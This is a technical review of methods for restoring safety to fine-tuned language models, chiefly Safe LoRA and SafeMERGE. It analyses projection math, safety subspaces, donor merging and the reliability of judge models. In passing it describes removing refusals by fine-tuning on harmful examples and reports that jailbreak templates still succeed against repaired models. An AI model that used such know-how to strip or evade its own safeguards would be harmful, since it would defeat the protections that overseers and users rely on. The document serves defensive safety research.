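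Altaf found that updates from fine-tuning the same Qwen model on instructions, Wikipedia text and code shared about 20% of their strongest output directions, compared with 4% for random directions. Yet the signed cosines between these updates were at most 0.006. Altaf concludes that the overlap reflects directions that fine-tuning uses in general. A task update could therefore overlap with V's strong directions, and get a high ρ, only because both came from fine-tuning the same network.

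Marchenko Breneur and colleagues retested Safe LoRA at a threshold of 0.5 on the two models they had fine-tuned with unsafe examples. On Gemma, the rate of failed refusals fell from 48.9% to 4.0%. On Llama, it did not improve (60.6% before the repair and 62.1% after). At a threshold of 0.35, the test selected so little that the repaired models barely differed from the unrepaired ones. Both models had the same training data, so a difference in V's spectrum could explain the result, but the models also differ in many other ways.

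A simple, direct test would be to compute ρ for random updates in every module of a model and compare the ranking with the one from an actual fine-tune. If the same modules ranked lowest in both, V would determine the selection, and the user could list those modules before fine-tuning.

### Why the exact projector should do nothing

Hsu and colleagues derived C as a fast substitute for Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which is a true projection when the inverse exists. But for the modules they repaired, applying Ĉ either changes nothing or is impossible because the inverse doesn't exist.

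If V is square and invertible, then (VᵀV)⁻¹ = V⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹, and so

Ĉ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every update as it was. Every module would score exactly 1, and replacing ΔW_f with ĈΔW_f would change nothing. All 64 of the Llama-2 modules with adapters are square. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, rely on the same geometry when they split updates using the singular directions of the pretrained weights: in a square matrix those directions span the whole space, so no part of an update falls outside them.

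If V has more columns than rows, VᵀV has no inverse. In a value module of Llama-3-8B, for example, VᵀV is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with a rank of at most 1,024. Only a module with more rows than columns, such as the MLP matrix that expands each token's list of numbers, gives a projection that removes something.

Yet Ĉ had a large effect in the experiments. On a scale of 1 to 5, it lowered Llama-2's average harmfulness from 4.66 to 1.18 after the harmful fine-tune, and from 2.25 to 1.06 after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The original model scored 1.058. The matrix the software computed was therefore far from the identity.

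V may have been numerically rank deficient, meaning that some of its singular values were too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. Forming VᵀV makes this more likely because it squares the singular values. If the smallest is a ten-thousandth of the largest, squaring makes it a hundred-millionth, a difference too large for single-precision arithmetic, which keeps only about seven significant digits. The computed inverse can then be badly wrong.

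However, rank deficiency alone is not an obvious explanation. A projection would probably have to drop most of its directions to remove most of an ordinary update. But in the seven model pairs that Altaf measured, which did not include Llama-2, between 96% and 99% of V's singular values were at least a hundredth of the largest. Hsu and colleagues do not explain why a formula that should return the identity repaired the model, and the question remains open.

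### Repair by shrinking the update

C multiplies the j-th direction by σ_j²/‖V‖_F, which grows in proportion to the size of V, whereas a true projection multiplies each direction by 1 or 0 however large V is. In the worked example, C made the update longer only because V had entries as large as 3. With V = diag(0.03, 0.01), the score would still be 0.63, but CΔW_f would be about 1% as long as ΔW_f.

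In practice, V's entries are small. C multiplies the part of an update along V's strongest direction by ‖V‖_F times that direction's share of V's energy. In Altaf's Alpaca fine-tune of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the changes to all 168 modules had a combined Frobenius norm of 10.4, or about 0.8 for a typical module, and the strongest direction held 4.2% of the energy on average. A C built from those changes would keep about 3% of a task update along V's strongest direction and less along the others. Released chat models have usually had more training, but even if V were ten times as large, C would keep only about a third of the update along V's strongest direction.

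If this estimate carries over to Llama-2, Safe LoRA's "projection" comes close to deleting the task update in each selected module. Repairing every module would then return roughly the original chat model. The results that Hsu and colleagues report for models fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples fit this prediction:

| Model and training | Measure | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
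| Llama-2, LoRA | Harmfulness (1–5) | 1.058 | 4.66 | 1.055 |
| | MT-Bench (1–10) | 6.31 | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| Llama-2, full fine-tuning | Harmfulness (1–5) | 1.058 | 4.71 | 1.05 |
| | MT-Bench (1–10) | 6.31 | 4.33 | 6.40 |
| Llama-3, LoRA | Harmfulness (1–5) | 1.097 | 4.64 | 1.10 |
| | MT-Bench (1–10) | 5.18 | 5.85 | 5.05 |

For Llama-2 with LoRA, the share of harmful prompts that drew no refusal was 3.03% both before fine-tuning and after the repair. The Llama-3 results are the most informative because fine-tuning happened to raise that model's MT-Bench score, and the repair removed the gain along with the harm. Hsu and colleagues attribute the repaired model's low score to the original model's weakness on MT-Bench, which is what one would expect if the repair had restored the original model. Removing the adapter would have given nearly the same scores without the repair.

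Shrinking would also explain why C outperformed the projector it was meant to approximate, since a matrix that removed more of the harmful update would leave the model closer to the original.

This also affects the closeness measure they used to justify repairing every module after purely harmful training. That measure, based on 1/(1 + ‖CΔW_f − ΔW_f‖), came to 0.80 after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 0.45 after the harmful examples. Unlike ρ, it depends on the size of the update. If C nearly deletes the update, the distance in the formula is almost the size of the update itself, so the lower value could mean only that the harmful fine-tune moved the weights further.

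To test whether C's choice of directions matters, one could compare CΔW_f with the same update multiplied by a single number that reduces it to the same size, doing this for each selected update. Altaf ran a similar control on a different method, which edits the difference between a base and an instruct model by shrinking its weaker directions. In one version of the edit on Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.3% to 62.9%, while scaling the whole difference down to the same size gave 65.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, versions of both edits lowered accuracy. Choosing directions brought no clear advantage on either test, though neither measured safety.

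SafeMERGE uses C only to compute ρ, so it avoids the shrinking problem, but ρ is still insensitive to sign and dependent on V's spectrum.

### What a low score could still predict

A score can be useful for choosing modules even if it doesn't measure what its name suggests. In their test on dialogue summaries mixed with harmful examples, Hsu and colleagues repaired the seven lowest-scoring modules of Llama-2. Harmfulness fell from 2.63 to 1.30, while the summary score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. If C nearly deletes an update, removing the fine-tuning updates from 11% of the modules restored most of the lost safety. The score was therefore useful for choosing which modules to repair, unless repairing any seven modules would have worked as well.

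The formula involves only energy, so it cannot explain why those modules would matter. Qi, Tang and Zhu show that energy can be a poor guide to how much part of an update affects performance. They removed the part of each post-training update that only rescales the pretrained singular values. In 24 of the 25 cases where post-training had helped, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks stayed within 4.3 points of the full model, even though larger updates can have more of their energy in that part. Similarly, the directions in which an update is largest may differ from those that change refusals.

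Outperforming Euclidean distance does not establish what the cosine score measures either, since a score could beat a poor alternative for several reasons. The cosine score might track overlap with V's strongest directions, which would help if those directions carry safety training. Or it might select query modules because of their shape and spectrum, and these fine-tunes might happen to do the most harm in those modules. In that case, always repairing the query modules would work as well as the cosine test and would not require the base model.

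## Does the difference between a base and an aligned model isolate safety?

V's strongest directions may have little to do with safety, because V also contains everything else the model learned in post-training, including following instructions, keeping to a chat format and using a polite tone.

V can even include improvements in maths. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* that Llama-2-7B solved 5% of GSM8K problems as a base model and 20% as a chat model. Its average harmfulness fell from 4.27 to 1.74 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of the gain in maths may come from giving answers in the expected form, but that change is also part of V and is unrelated to safety.

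### The case for using V

Companies that release open models often publish both the base and the chat version, so V can often be computed without any extra training. V should also include the effects of safety training, because developers teach safety explicitly only in post-training.

Hsu and colleagues tested whether the rest of V matters. They replaced the base model with a chat model that they had fine-tuned on a few harmful examples until it lost its safety training. The new V was the difference between a safe and an unsafe chat model, so it should contain much less about format or instruction following. They used each version of V to repair a model trained only on harmful examples, and the harmfulness scores were nearly the same.

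This result is weaker support than it seems. Hsu and colleagues repaired every module in this experiment, so it tested the projection and not the selection of modules. If C nearly deletes any update it multiplies, as the estimate for small V suggests, both versions would restore the original chat model whatever directions they contained. The new V was also a harmful update with its sign reversed, and C is the same for V and −V, so the reversal had no effect on C. A true projection onto the directions of this V would tend to preserve other harmful updates, so the repair should have worked worse. It worked equally well, which shrinking explains more easily than safety directions do.

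### Keeping and removing V's strongest directions

Ponkshe and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether V isolates safety. They used base and aligned versions of five models: Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B, and Qwen-2.5 at 1.5B, 3B and 7B. They fine-tuned all the weights of the aligned models on three kinds of data:

- **Useful:** 20,000 maths problems from MetaMathQA.
- **Harmful:** 4,000 unsafe question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a safety dataset.
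- **Contaminated:** a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful pairs.

They measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K. For harmfulness, they used AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests, and had GPT-4o-mini score the responses from 1 to 5.

For each weight matrix, they took the k strongest output directions of V as the columns of a matrix U_k and formed

P_k = U_kU_kᵀ

Unlike C, P_k is a true projection. P_kΔW_f is the part of a task update ΔW_f that lies in those k directions, and subtracting P_kΔW_f from ΔW_f removes that part. Two controls used the same number of directions. One used k of V's own directions chosen at random, and the other used the k strongest directions of a random matrix.

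The share of an update's energy that survived the projection rose linearly with k, so a quarter of the directions kept about a quarter of the energy, whether they were V's strongest or came from either control. This held for both useful and harmful updates, so harmful updates lay no further from V's main directions than maths updates did.

That is a problem for the cosine test, because an update that spreads its energy evenly over V's directions scores about the same as a random one. Ponkshe and colleagues did not test adapters. If adapters behaved like these full fine-tunes, the fine-tune would have little influence on which modules the test selects. Adapters could behave differently, because a rank-8 update has all its energy in at most eight output directions and even a modest overlap with V could change its score.

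The effect on behaviour differed even though the energy was the same. The table shows the results of keeping only a quarter of the directions. The accuracy rows are for the useful fine-tune and the harmfulness rows are for the harmful one.

| Model | Measure | Aligned model | V's strongest quarter | Random quarter of V | Quarter from a random matrix | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Accuracy (%) | 47 | 53 | 50 | 50 | 61 |
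| | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 2.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | Accuracy (%) | 61 | 64 | 63 | 63 | 72 |
| | Harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.71 | 1.55 | 1.50 | 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Accuracy (%) | 74 | 74 | 75 | 75 | 81 |
| | Harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.44 | 1.40 | 2.12 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Accuracy (%) | 13 | 21 | 16 | 17 | 36 |
| | Harmfulness | 2.80 | 3.29 | 3.11 | 3.05 | 4.07 |
| Llama-2 7B | Accuracy (%) | 20 | 24 | 23 | 23 | 30 |
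| | Harmfulness | 1.74 | 2.34 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 3.41 |

V's strongest directions made harmful updates more harmful than the controls did, and in four of the five models they also made maths updates more useful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect on behaviour, and that the directions amplify usefulness and harm equally.

The evidence is stronger for the first conclusion than for the second. In Llama-2, V's strongest quarter produced 36% of the harm that the whole update caused, compared with 10% for a random quarter. For accuracy, the shares were 40% and 30%. In the two larger Qwen models, the strongest quarter's advantage over a random quarter was also bigger for harm than for maths, while in the two smallest models it was about the same for both. Accuracy differences of a point or two could be due to chance, and the harm and accuracy scales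 are hard to compare. Still, V's strongest directions may be somewhat more related to safety than to maths, though they are far from specific to safety.

Removing V's strongest directions from the contaminated updates reduced accuracy along with harmfulness. As Ponkshe and colleagues removed more of these directions, harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random ones, but accuracy fell faster, so targeting V was worse than choosing directions at random.

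The tables for this experiment are confusing because the text describes removing directions, but the captions describe keeping them and the scores rise with the fraction. Whether the directions were kept or removed, the choice of directions made little difference in Llama-2. At a fraction of one half, accuracy was 25% or 26% and harmfulness was between 2.09 and 2.15 for V's strongest directions and both controls. The whole contaminated update gave 30% accuracy and a harmfulness score of 3.08.

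Ponkshe and colleagues also checked whether the projections had damaged the models. In the two smaller Qwen models, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within about a point at every setting. The models refused only 3–6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The changes in harmfulness therefore do not seem to come from a general loss of ability or from refusing everything.

### Would a purer safety update work better?

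Because V may be too broad, Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether an update from safety training alone isolates safety better. They trained base models only on the safe answers in BeaverTails, and the strongest directions of the resulting updates again amplified both maths ability and harmful behaviour.

These models were not very safe, though. Safety tuning lowered Llama-2's harmfulness only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the official chat model scored 1.74. Such a weak safety update may be poor evidence of what a stronger one would contain. Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the experiments on Llama-3.2 1B with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and report the same pattern.

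They then looked for a safety subspace outside V's strongest directions by comparing the updates with each other. For each update, they took the fewest output directions that held a chosen share of its energy. The overlap between two such sets is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖_F² / min(k₁, k₂)

where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the two sets of directions, and k₁ and k₂ are their sizes. The overlap is 1 if the smaller set lies wholly inside the space spanned by the larger one, and 0 if the sets are at right angles. For random sets in d dimensions, the expected value is max(k₁, k₂)/d.

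All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any of the five models. If safety had its own subspace, one would expect these two to overlap most, since one adds safety and the other removes it. In the main comparison, the useful and harmful updates were the most similar pair. For the safety-tuned models, the safety update overlapped most with the maths update and much less with the harmful one, even though the safety and harmful data both came from BeaverTails.

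This is weaker evidence than the projection results because the overlap, like Altaf's measure, ignores sign, and a high value may only reflect directions that all fine-tuning uses. The useful and harmful fine-tunes could also be more alike simply because they started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, whereas V came from a company's much longer post-training. The comparison shows no sign of a safety subspace, but it could miss one.

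### Safety adapters and the model's main directions

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained LoRA adapters on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) paired with safe answers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a separate jailbreak test, fell from 18.3% to 0.45%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 54.5% to 53.5%. Full fine-tuning on the same data almost eliminated successful attacks but reduced MMLU accuracy to 9.3%.

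To explain the difference, Mou and colleagues compared each safety update with W₀, the model's weights before safety training. They took the eight strongest input directions of each and measured the cosine between every pair. The largest cosines were typically below 0.1 for adapters and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They argue that a safety adapter works in a space nearly at right angles to the one the model already uses, so it does not interfere with existing skills.

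The adapter results were reported without a comparison to chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.016. With 64 pairs in each of the 224 modules of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest cosine from random directions would be about 0.06. A value below 0.1 is therefore close to what an adapter with random directions would give. It shows that safety adapters largely avoid the model's strongest input directions, but not that safety has special directions of its own.

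Mou and colleagues' comparison with other adapters is more informative. They trained one adapter for Llama-3.1 on 4,000 finance examples and another on 4,000 code examples. Both overlapped more with W₀'s main directions than the safety adapter did, and both damaged general performance more. Safety training therefore differed from two other kinds of training in a way that random directions cannot explain, although they tested only one model and one dataset for each subject.

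The two papers can both be right because Mou and colleagues compare safety updates with the existing weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues compare them with other updates. Suppose a module has the weights W₀ = diag(10, 1), so its main direction is the first axis. A maths update adds 0.1 to the bottom-right entry and a safety update subtracts 0.1 from it. Both updates are at right angles to W₀'s main direction, as Mou and colleagues found for safety. But the two updates lie along the same direction, so no projection can remove one and keep the other.

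Ponkshe and colleagues also changed all the weights in training, whereas SafeMERGE uses adapters for both the task and the donor. Mou and colleagues found that full fine-tuning overlaps with the model's main directions much more than adapters do, so the entanglement that Ponkshe and colleagues found could be weaker in SafeMERGE. Measuring how much of a maths adapter and a harmful adapter lies in V's strongest directions would show whether it is.

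Even if safety adapters are distinct, the cosine test may not detect the difference. Mou and colleagues compared input directions, which do not affect ρ. They also found that safety adapters changed the model's internal activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts, but more on jailbreak prompts. ρ is the same for every prompt, so it cannot reflect this variation.

Their results are better evidence for the donor than for V. If a small adapter can add refusal with little harm to other skills, merging part of that adapter into the model is a reasonable way to restore safety, wherever the task update damaged it.

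### Choosing the two reference models

V also depends on which two models a user subtracts. Djuhera and colleagues compared two versions of V for Qwen-2, one built with the base model and the other with a model trained on 500 safety examples. Most of the projections in Safe LoRA stayed the same, and the main difference was that the threshold needed rescaling. They write that this carries over to SafeMERGE. If so, the choice of pair changes the modules' scores but mostly preserves their ranking.

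Their description doesn't make clear which models they subtracted, and that affects how reassuring this result is. If they subtracted the base model from the safety-tuned one, the new V was the old V plus a small safety update, so similar results were almost guaranteed. If they subtracted the instruct model instead, the new V reflected only safety training, and the agreement would be much stronger evidence. They also say that an off-the-shelf instruct model is "not sufficient", which is hard to reconcile with their main experiments, where they built V from ordinary base and instruct models.

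The aligned model may also have little safety training for V to capture. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared their method with Safe LoRA on Mistral-7B. Building V from Mistral-7B-Instruct gave poor results, so they replaced it with Zephyr-7B, another chat model based on Mistral-7B. Mistral's instruct models are known to be weakly aligned. In tests by Mou and colleagues, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against a later version 56.7% of the time, compared with 18.3% for Llama-3.1.

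Zephyr helped only a little. These are the percentages of responses that GPT-4o judged safe in four categories of harmful request:

| Category | Mistral-7B | With Safe LoRA, using Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 9.2 | 24.2 |
| Psychological harm | 20.5 | 31.2 |
| Drugs and weapons | 18.1 | 26.7 |
| Economic crime | 16.5 | 25.0 |

The Safe LoRA model had a higher share of safe responses than plain Mistral-7B on two of five broader benchmarks and a lower share on the other three. Zephyr was safer than the Safe LoRA model on all five, with 44.5% safe responses on AdvBench compared with 25.1%. Hashemzadeh and colleagues had less reason to tune a competing method than their own, but they used thresholds of 0.85 to 0.95, far above the 0.35 that Hsu and colleagues used for Llama-2.

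A safe aligned model does not guarantee a useful V either. Hsu and colleagues attribute weaker results on Llama-3 to its weaker alignment, but their test on Gemma does not fit that explanation. The original Gemma was slightly safer than Llama-2, with an average harmfulness score of 1.03. After they fine-tuned it on dialogue summaries mixed with harmful examples, its score rose to 3.80. Safe LoRA lowered that only to 2.21, compared with 1.30 for Llama-2 after the same treatment. Fine-tuning had damaged Gemma more than Llama-2, which may account for some of the difference.

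### What a ranking of modules needs

Ponkshe and colleagues list Safe LoRA among the methods that depend on a safety subspace, but did not test it. Their results are still a serious objection to Safe LoRA, because it uses V to decide which parts of an update to keep. If V's strongest directions affect both maths and harm, projecting an update onto them cannot keep one without the other.

SafeMERGE depends less on V isolating safety, because it uses V only to rank the modules. The ranking can still work if safety is thoroughly mixed with other skills inside every module, as long as the low-scoring modules are the ones where merging restores the most safety with the least loss of skill.

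Ponkshe and colleagues repeated their projections on each of ten layers of Qwen-2.5 1.5B and found none where safety and maths separated cleanly. But they tested for separation within each layer, whereas a ranking needs differences between modules. A module could mix safety and maths completely and still be responsible for much more of the harm than its neighbours.

Their results raise doubts about the order of the ranking. When V has a few strong directions and many weak ones, a low score usually means that little of the update lies in the strong directions, where harmful updates did the most harm. If the same pattern holds between modules, then contrary to the hypothesis behind Safe LoRA, the cosine test selects modules where fine-tuning had relatively little effect for its size and leaves alone the ones where it did the most damage.

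SafeMERGE could still work under those conditions, because diluting updates that have little effect would remove little task skill, and the donor could restore refusals without undoing the original damage. If merging the donor into the same number of high-scoring modules instead restored more safety, the test would be ranking the modules in the wrong order, at least for safety.

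## How much safety does selective merging restore, and does the selection do the work?

SafeMERGE makes fine-tuned models much safer with almost no loss of task skill. Across the 20 models that Djuhera and colleagues repaired, the average share of unsafe responses on DirectHarm fell from 23.6% to 9.2%. It is much less clear whether the cosine test is responsible for the improvement, because they never compared merging the modules it selects with merging the same number of modules picked at random.

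### Results on 20 fine-tuned models

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five tasks. Two were the school maths of GSM8K and the biomedical questions of PubMedQA. The other three (TeleData, TeleQnA and TSpecLLM) consist of questions about telecoms standards and engineering. They measured harmfulness on both DirectHarm and HexPhi and compared SafeMERGE with four other defences:

- **SafeInstruct** mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data.
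- **RESTA** trains an adapter on harmful data and subtracts half of it from the fine-tuned model.
- **RESTA-Instruct** merges the whole fine-tuned model with the aligned model.
- **Safe LoRA** projects the task update in the selected modules.

Three of the 20 cases show the range of results. All figures are percentages.

| Model and task | Measure | Original | Fine-tuned | SafeInstruct | RESTA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
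|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, GSM8K | Accuracy | 73.80 | 78.24 | 77.40 | 74.20 | 77.90 | 78.50 |
| | DirectHarm | 11.3 | 28.3 | 12.5 | 11.9 | 15.1 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2, GSM8K | Accuracy | 58.38 | 70.13 | 72.69 | 60.73 | 74.37 | 72.90 |
| | DirectHarm | 18.2 | 25.3 | 13.7 | 18.8 | 22.3 | 8.2 |
| Llama-2, PubMedQA | Accuracy | 55.20 | 72.60 | 71.20 | 57.10 | 71.40 | 72.20 |
| | DirectHarm | 5.0 | 12.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 10.7 | 8.1 |

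Across 40 comparisons using two sets of harmful prompts, SafeMERGE had the lowest harmfulness rate of the five defences in 35 and tied for the lowest in two. RESTA was safer in the other three, all on Llama-2. On PubMedQA, RESTA had a harmfulness rate of 5.8% on DirectHarm, compared with 8.1% for SafeMERGE, but it lost 15.5 of the 17.4 points of accuracy that the model had gained from fine-tuning. Few users would accept that trade, since the original chat model is even safer and needs no fine-tuning.

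SafeMERGE's task score was never more than 0.7 points below the fine-tuned model's, and in nine cases it was higher. Most of these gains are too small to be meaningful. For example, Llama-3.1's rise from 78.24% to 78.50% is a difference of three or four problems out of 1,319.

The maths and biomedical models also kept their general ability, with scores on MMLU and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, staying within half a point of the original models. The MMLU result is weak evidence for Llama-2, though, because its original score of 23.6% is no better than guessing among four options. Djuhera and colleagues also did not test whether the repaired models refuse harmless requests that only sound dangerous. This is an obvious risk because the donor was trained to refuse over ten passes through its data.

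### How far to trust the harmfulness rates

The second judge, ShieldGemma, gave rates 0.2 to 1.3 points lower than Llama Guard's for every maths and biomedical model, and the ranking of the defences barely changed. This rules out the results being a quirk of one judge, but both automatic judges could be making the same error.

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) checked Llama Guard 3 against 100 hand-labelled responses. Its agreement with their labels, corrected for chance, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 for a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark. Llama Guard marked too many responses as unsafe. Many of the 100 responses came from jailbreak attacks, so the error may be smaller on direct requests. If the error is not smaller, the true rates of unsafe responses for both fine-tuned and repaired models are lower than those in the table.

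Djuhera and colleagues also give only one figure for each setting, so their results don't show how much scores vary between training runs. Two tables by Hsu and colleagues suggest how large this variation can be. Both cover Llama-2 fine-tuned on dialogue summaries with about 10% harmful examples. The harmfulness score before repair is 2.63 in one table and 1.53 in the other, but after repair it is 1.30 in both.

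Tuning may have helped SafeMERGE a little. Djuhera and colleagues chose its settings on the test prompts, and it had three to tune (the donor, τ and α), while Safe LoRA had only τ. Their held-out check covered only one model and task, but the telecoms results, which reused the thresholds from the earlier experiments, are further evidence that tuning had a limited effect. Tuning could explain a lead of a point or two over a rival method, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 28.3% to 8.8%.

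A more serious limit is that all the harmful prompts were direct requests. Djuhera and colleagues deliberately left out jailbreaks because they were studying accidental loss of safety. Ma and colleagues found that a merged model's response to direct requests is a poor predictor of its resistance to jailbreaks. They merged a maths skill into two of the models that SafeMERGE repairs, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the skill at 60% or full strength, both models complied with roughly a tenth or fewer of the direct requests. They then put the same requests into six well-known jailbreak templates, such as a scene in a thriller, and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt worked. It succeeded for 66–76% of requests on Qwen and 22–24% on Llama.

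The same attack succeeded against the original Qwen model 76% of the time, so the merge did not cause this weakness. But a repair could lower Qwen's DirectHarm rate to 10% without making the model any harder to jailbreak.

### A rerun by another group

In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with SafeMERGE and Safe LoRA. They fine-tuned two Qwen-2.5 models on four tasks, including news classification and yes-or-no questions, using 9,000 examples per task. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses, averaged over the four tasks and two sets of harmful prompts.

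| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.4 | 47.5 | 40.6 | 37.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 43.4 | 54.8 | 52.2 | 42.0 |

The rerun confirms the main result. SafeMERGE reversed about 80% of the damage in the larger model and slightly more than all of it in the smaller one, while average task accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points. It also beat Safe LoRA on both models.

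The effect is smaller than in the original experiments, where the repaired Qwen-2.5-7B was safer than the original model after every task. Wang and colleagues used different prompts and a different judge, and they built V from a model with degraded safety instead of the base model. Their own method did even better, at 33.8% and 32.0%, but they ran both competing methods at default settings and had more incentive to tune their own carefully.

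### How much of the safety is new

A repair can restore safety that fine-tuning removed, or it can add safety that the original model never had. SafeMERGE does both, and the balance depends on the model. These are the DirectHarm rates for the models fine-tuned on GSM8K, with the rate of the safest donor candidate for comparison:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Safest donor | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
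| Llama-2-7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 5.8 | 10.1 |

Llama-2 started out very safe, and the repair restored most of the safety it had lost. Qwen-2's rate fell by 17.1 points, but fine-tuning had raised it by only 7.1, so it ended up 10 points lower than in the model Alibaba released.

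On all five tasks, the repaired Llama-2 was less safe than the original, while the repaired versions of the other three models were safer than theirs. For Llama-3.1 the margin is only 2.2 to 3.1 points, and all five comparisons use the same measurement of the original model, which has a standard error of about 1.6 points. For Qwen-2 the margin is 5.6 to 10 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

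The improvement must come mainly from the donor's extra training. Safe LoRA, which has no donor, ended below the original model's DirectHarm rate in only one of the 20 cases, and then by 0.3 points. SafeInstruct draws on the same public safety collection as the donor and involves no merging, yet it beat the original model in 11 cases. Anyone who wants a safer Qwen-2 could therefore get much of the benefit by adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data, if they control the training.

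In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) more directly separated the effect of preserving a model's existing safety from the effect of adding to it. They had a chat model write its own safety questions and answers, then made these 10% of the data in later fine-tuning. A second model flagged the unsafe answers. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct without safety data gave an average harmfulness rate of 6.3%. The rate was 5.0% when they included safety data but dropped the flagged examples, and 0.6% when they rewrote the flagged answers as safe ones. Most of the reduction therefore came from training on safe answers that the model had not given on its own.

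The choice of safety data matters just as much. In the same experiments, mixing in examples from the public BeaverTails dataset raised Llama-3's rate to 31.6%. A donor trained on poor examples could presumably do similar harm, and the cosine test would not detect it because ρ does not depend on the donor.

A simpler experiment would separate the two effects in SafeMERGE itself. It would merge the selected modules of the fine-tuned model with those of the original aligned model instead of the donor, which only shrinks the task update to α times its size. If harmfulness fell further with the real donor, the donor would account for the difference. Djuhera and colleagues do not report this test.

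### A small dose with a large effect

The repaired models' DirectHarm rates come surprisingly close to their donors'. For Llama-2, merging closed 77% of the gap between the fine-tuned model's rate and the donor's, although the model received only 9% of the donor's update, averaged over all its modules. For Qwen-2, merging closed 92% of the gap with 18% of the update.

But the effect of merging is sometimes roughly proportional to the share of the update added. When Ma and colleagues added 20% of an "uncensored" model's update to every part of Qwen-2.5-7B, the rate of harmful compliance rose from 19.5% to 26.8%. That increase was 18% of the increase from the full update.

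Selection could explain the difference if the chosen modules influence refusals far more than the others, because a small change to them would then have a large effect. But the damage from harmless fine-tuning might also be shallow, so that a slight push towards refusal anywhere in the network reverses it. Spreading the same total amount of merging evenly across all modules could distinguish between these explanations. For Llama-2, that means merging all 64 modules with α = 0.91 instead of 28 modules with α = 0.8. If the even merge made the model just as safe and preserved its maths ability, selecting modules would be unnecessary.

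### The same modules with two different repairs

The telecoms experiments come closest to separating the selection from the donor. Djuhera and colleagues describe using the same thresholds for Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE on these tasks. Since ρ depends only on the task update and V, both methods must then have selected the same modules, and only what they did to those modules differed. Averaged over the 12 telecoms models, the results were:

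| | Task score (%) | DirectHarm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.2 | 12.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 53.1 | 23.8 |
| RESTA-Instruct (all modules, no donor) | 46.7 | 13.6 |
| Safe LoRA (selected modules, no donor) | 51.4 | 14.6 |
| SafeMERGE (selected modules, donor) | 52.9 | 9.5 |

With the selection held fixed, replacing Safe LoRA's projection with a donor merge lowered the harmfulness rate by another five points and recovered a little task performance. The cosine test therefore does not explain this part of SafeMERGE's advantage.

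The paper's best evidence that changing some modules is better than changing all of them comes from the two methods without a donor. RESTA-Instruct pulls every module back towards the aligned model, whereas Safe LoRA changes only the selected ones. The resulting models were about equally safe, but Safe LoRA kept 90% of the gain in task score and RESTA-Instruct kept 62%.

The comparison is still rough, partly because RESTA-Instruct used one fixed strength, and a gentler merge would have kept more task skill. Farn and colleagues got much better results from whole-model merging when they tuned its strength for each task. The two methods also change a module differently, since RESTA-Instruct averages and Safe LoRA multiplies by C. Most importantly, Safe LoRA's success shows at most that changing a subset of modules is enough. A different subset of the same size might have worked equally well.

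### How many modules the repair needs

Djuhera and colleagues varied the threshold τ to see how the number of merged modules affects the result. As τ rises towards 1, where the method merges every module, the models become safer but worse at their task.

The full merge at τ = 1 is a fairer comparison than RESTA-Instruct because the donor is the same at every threshold. Task skill falls at high thresholds, so merging fewer modules has some value. This does not show which modules to merge, because adding modules at random, from none to all, would start and end at the same points.

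Merging as few as eight modules substantially reduced harmfulness in every model tested this way. With α = 0.8, merging eight of 64 modules brings in only 2.5% of the donor's update. Safe LoRA's earlier results were similar. When Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on dialogue summaries with no harmful examples, repairing seven modules lowered its harmfulness score from 1.27 to 1.06, the same as the original model's. In the version with harmful examples, only a few modules had notably low similarity scores.

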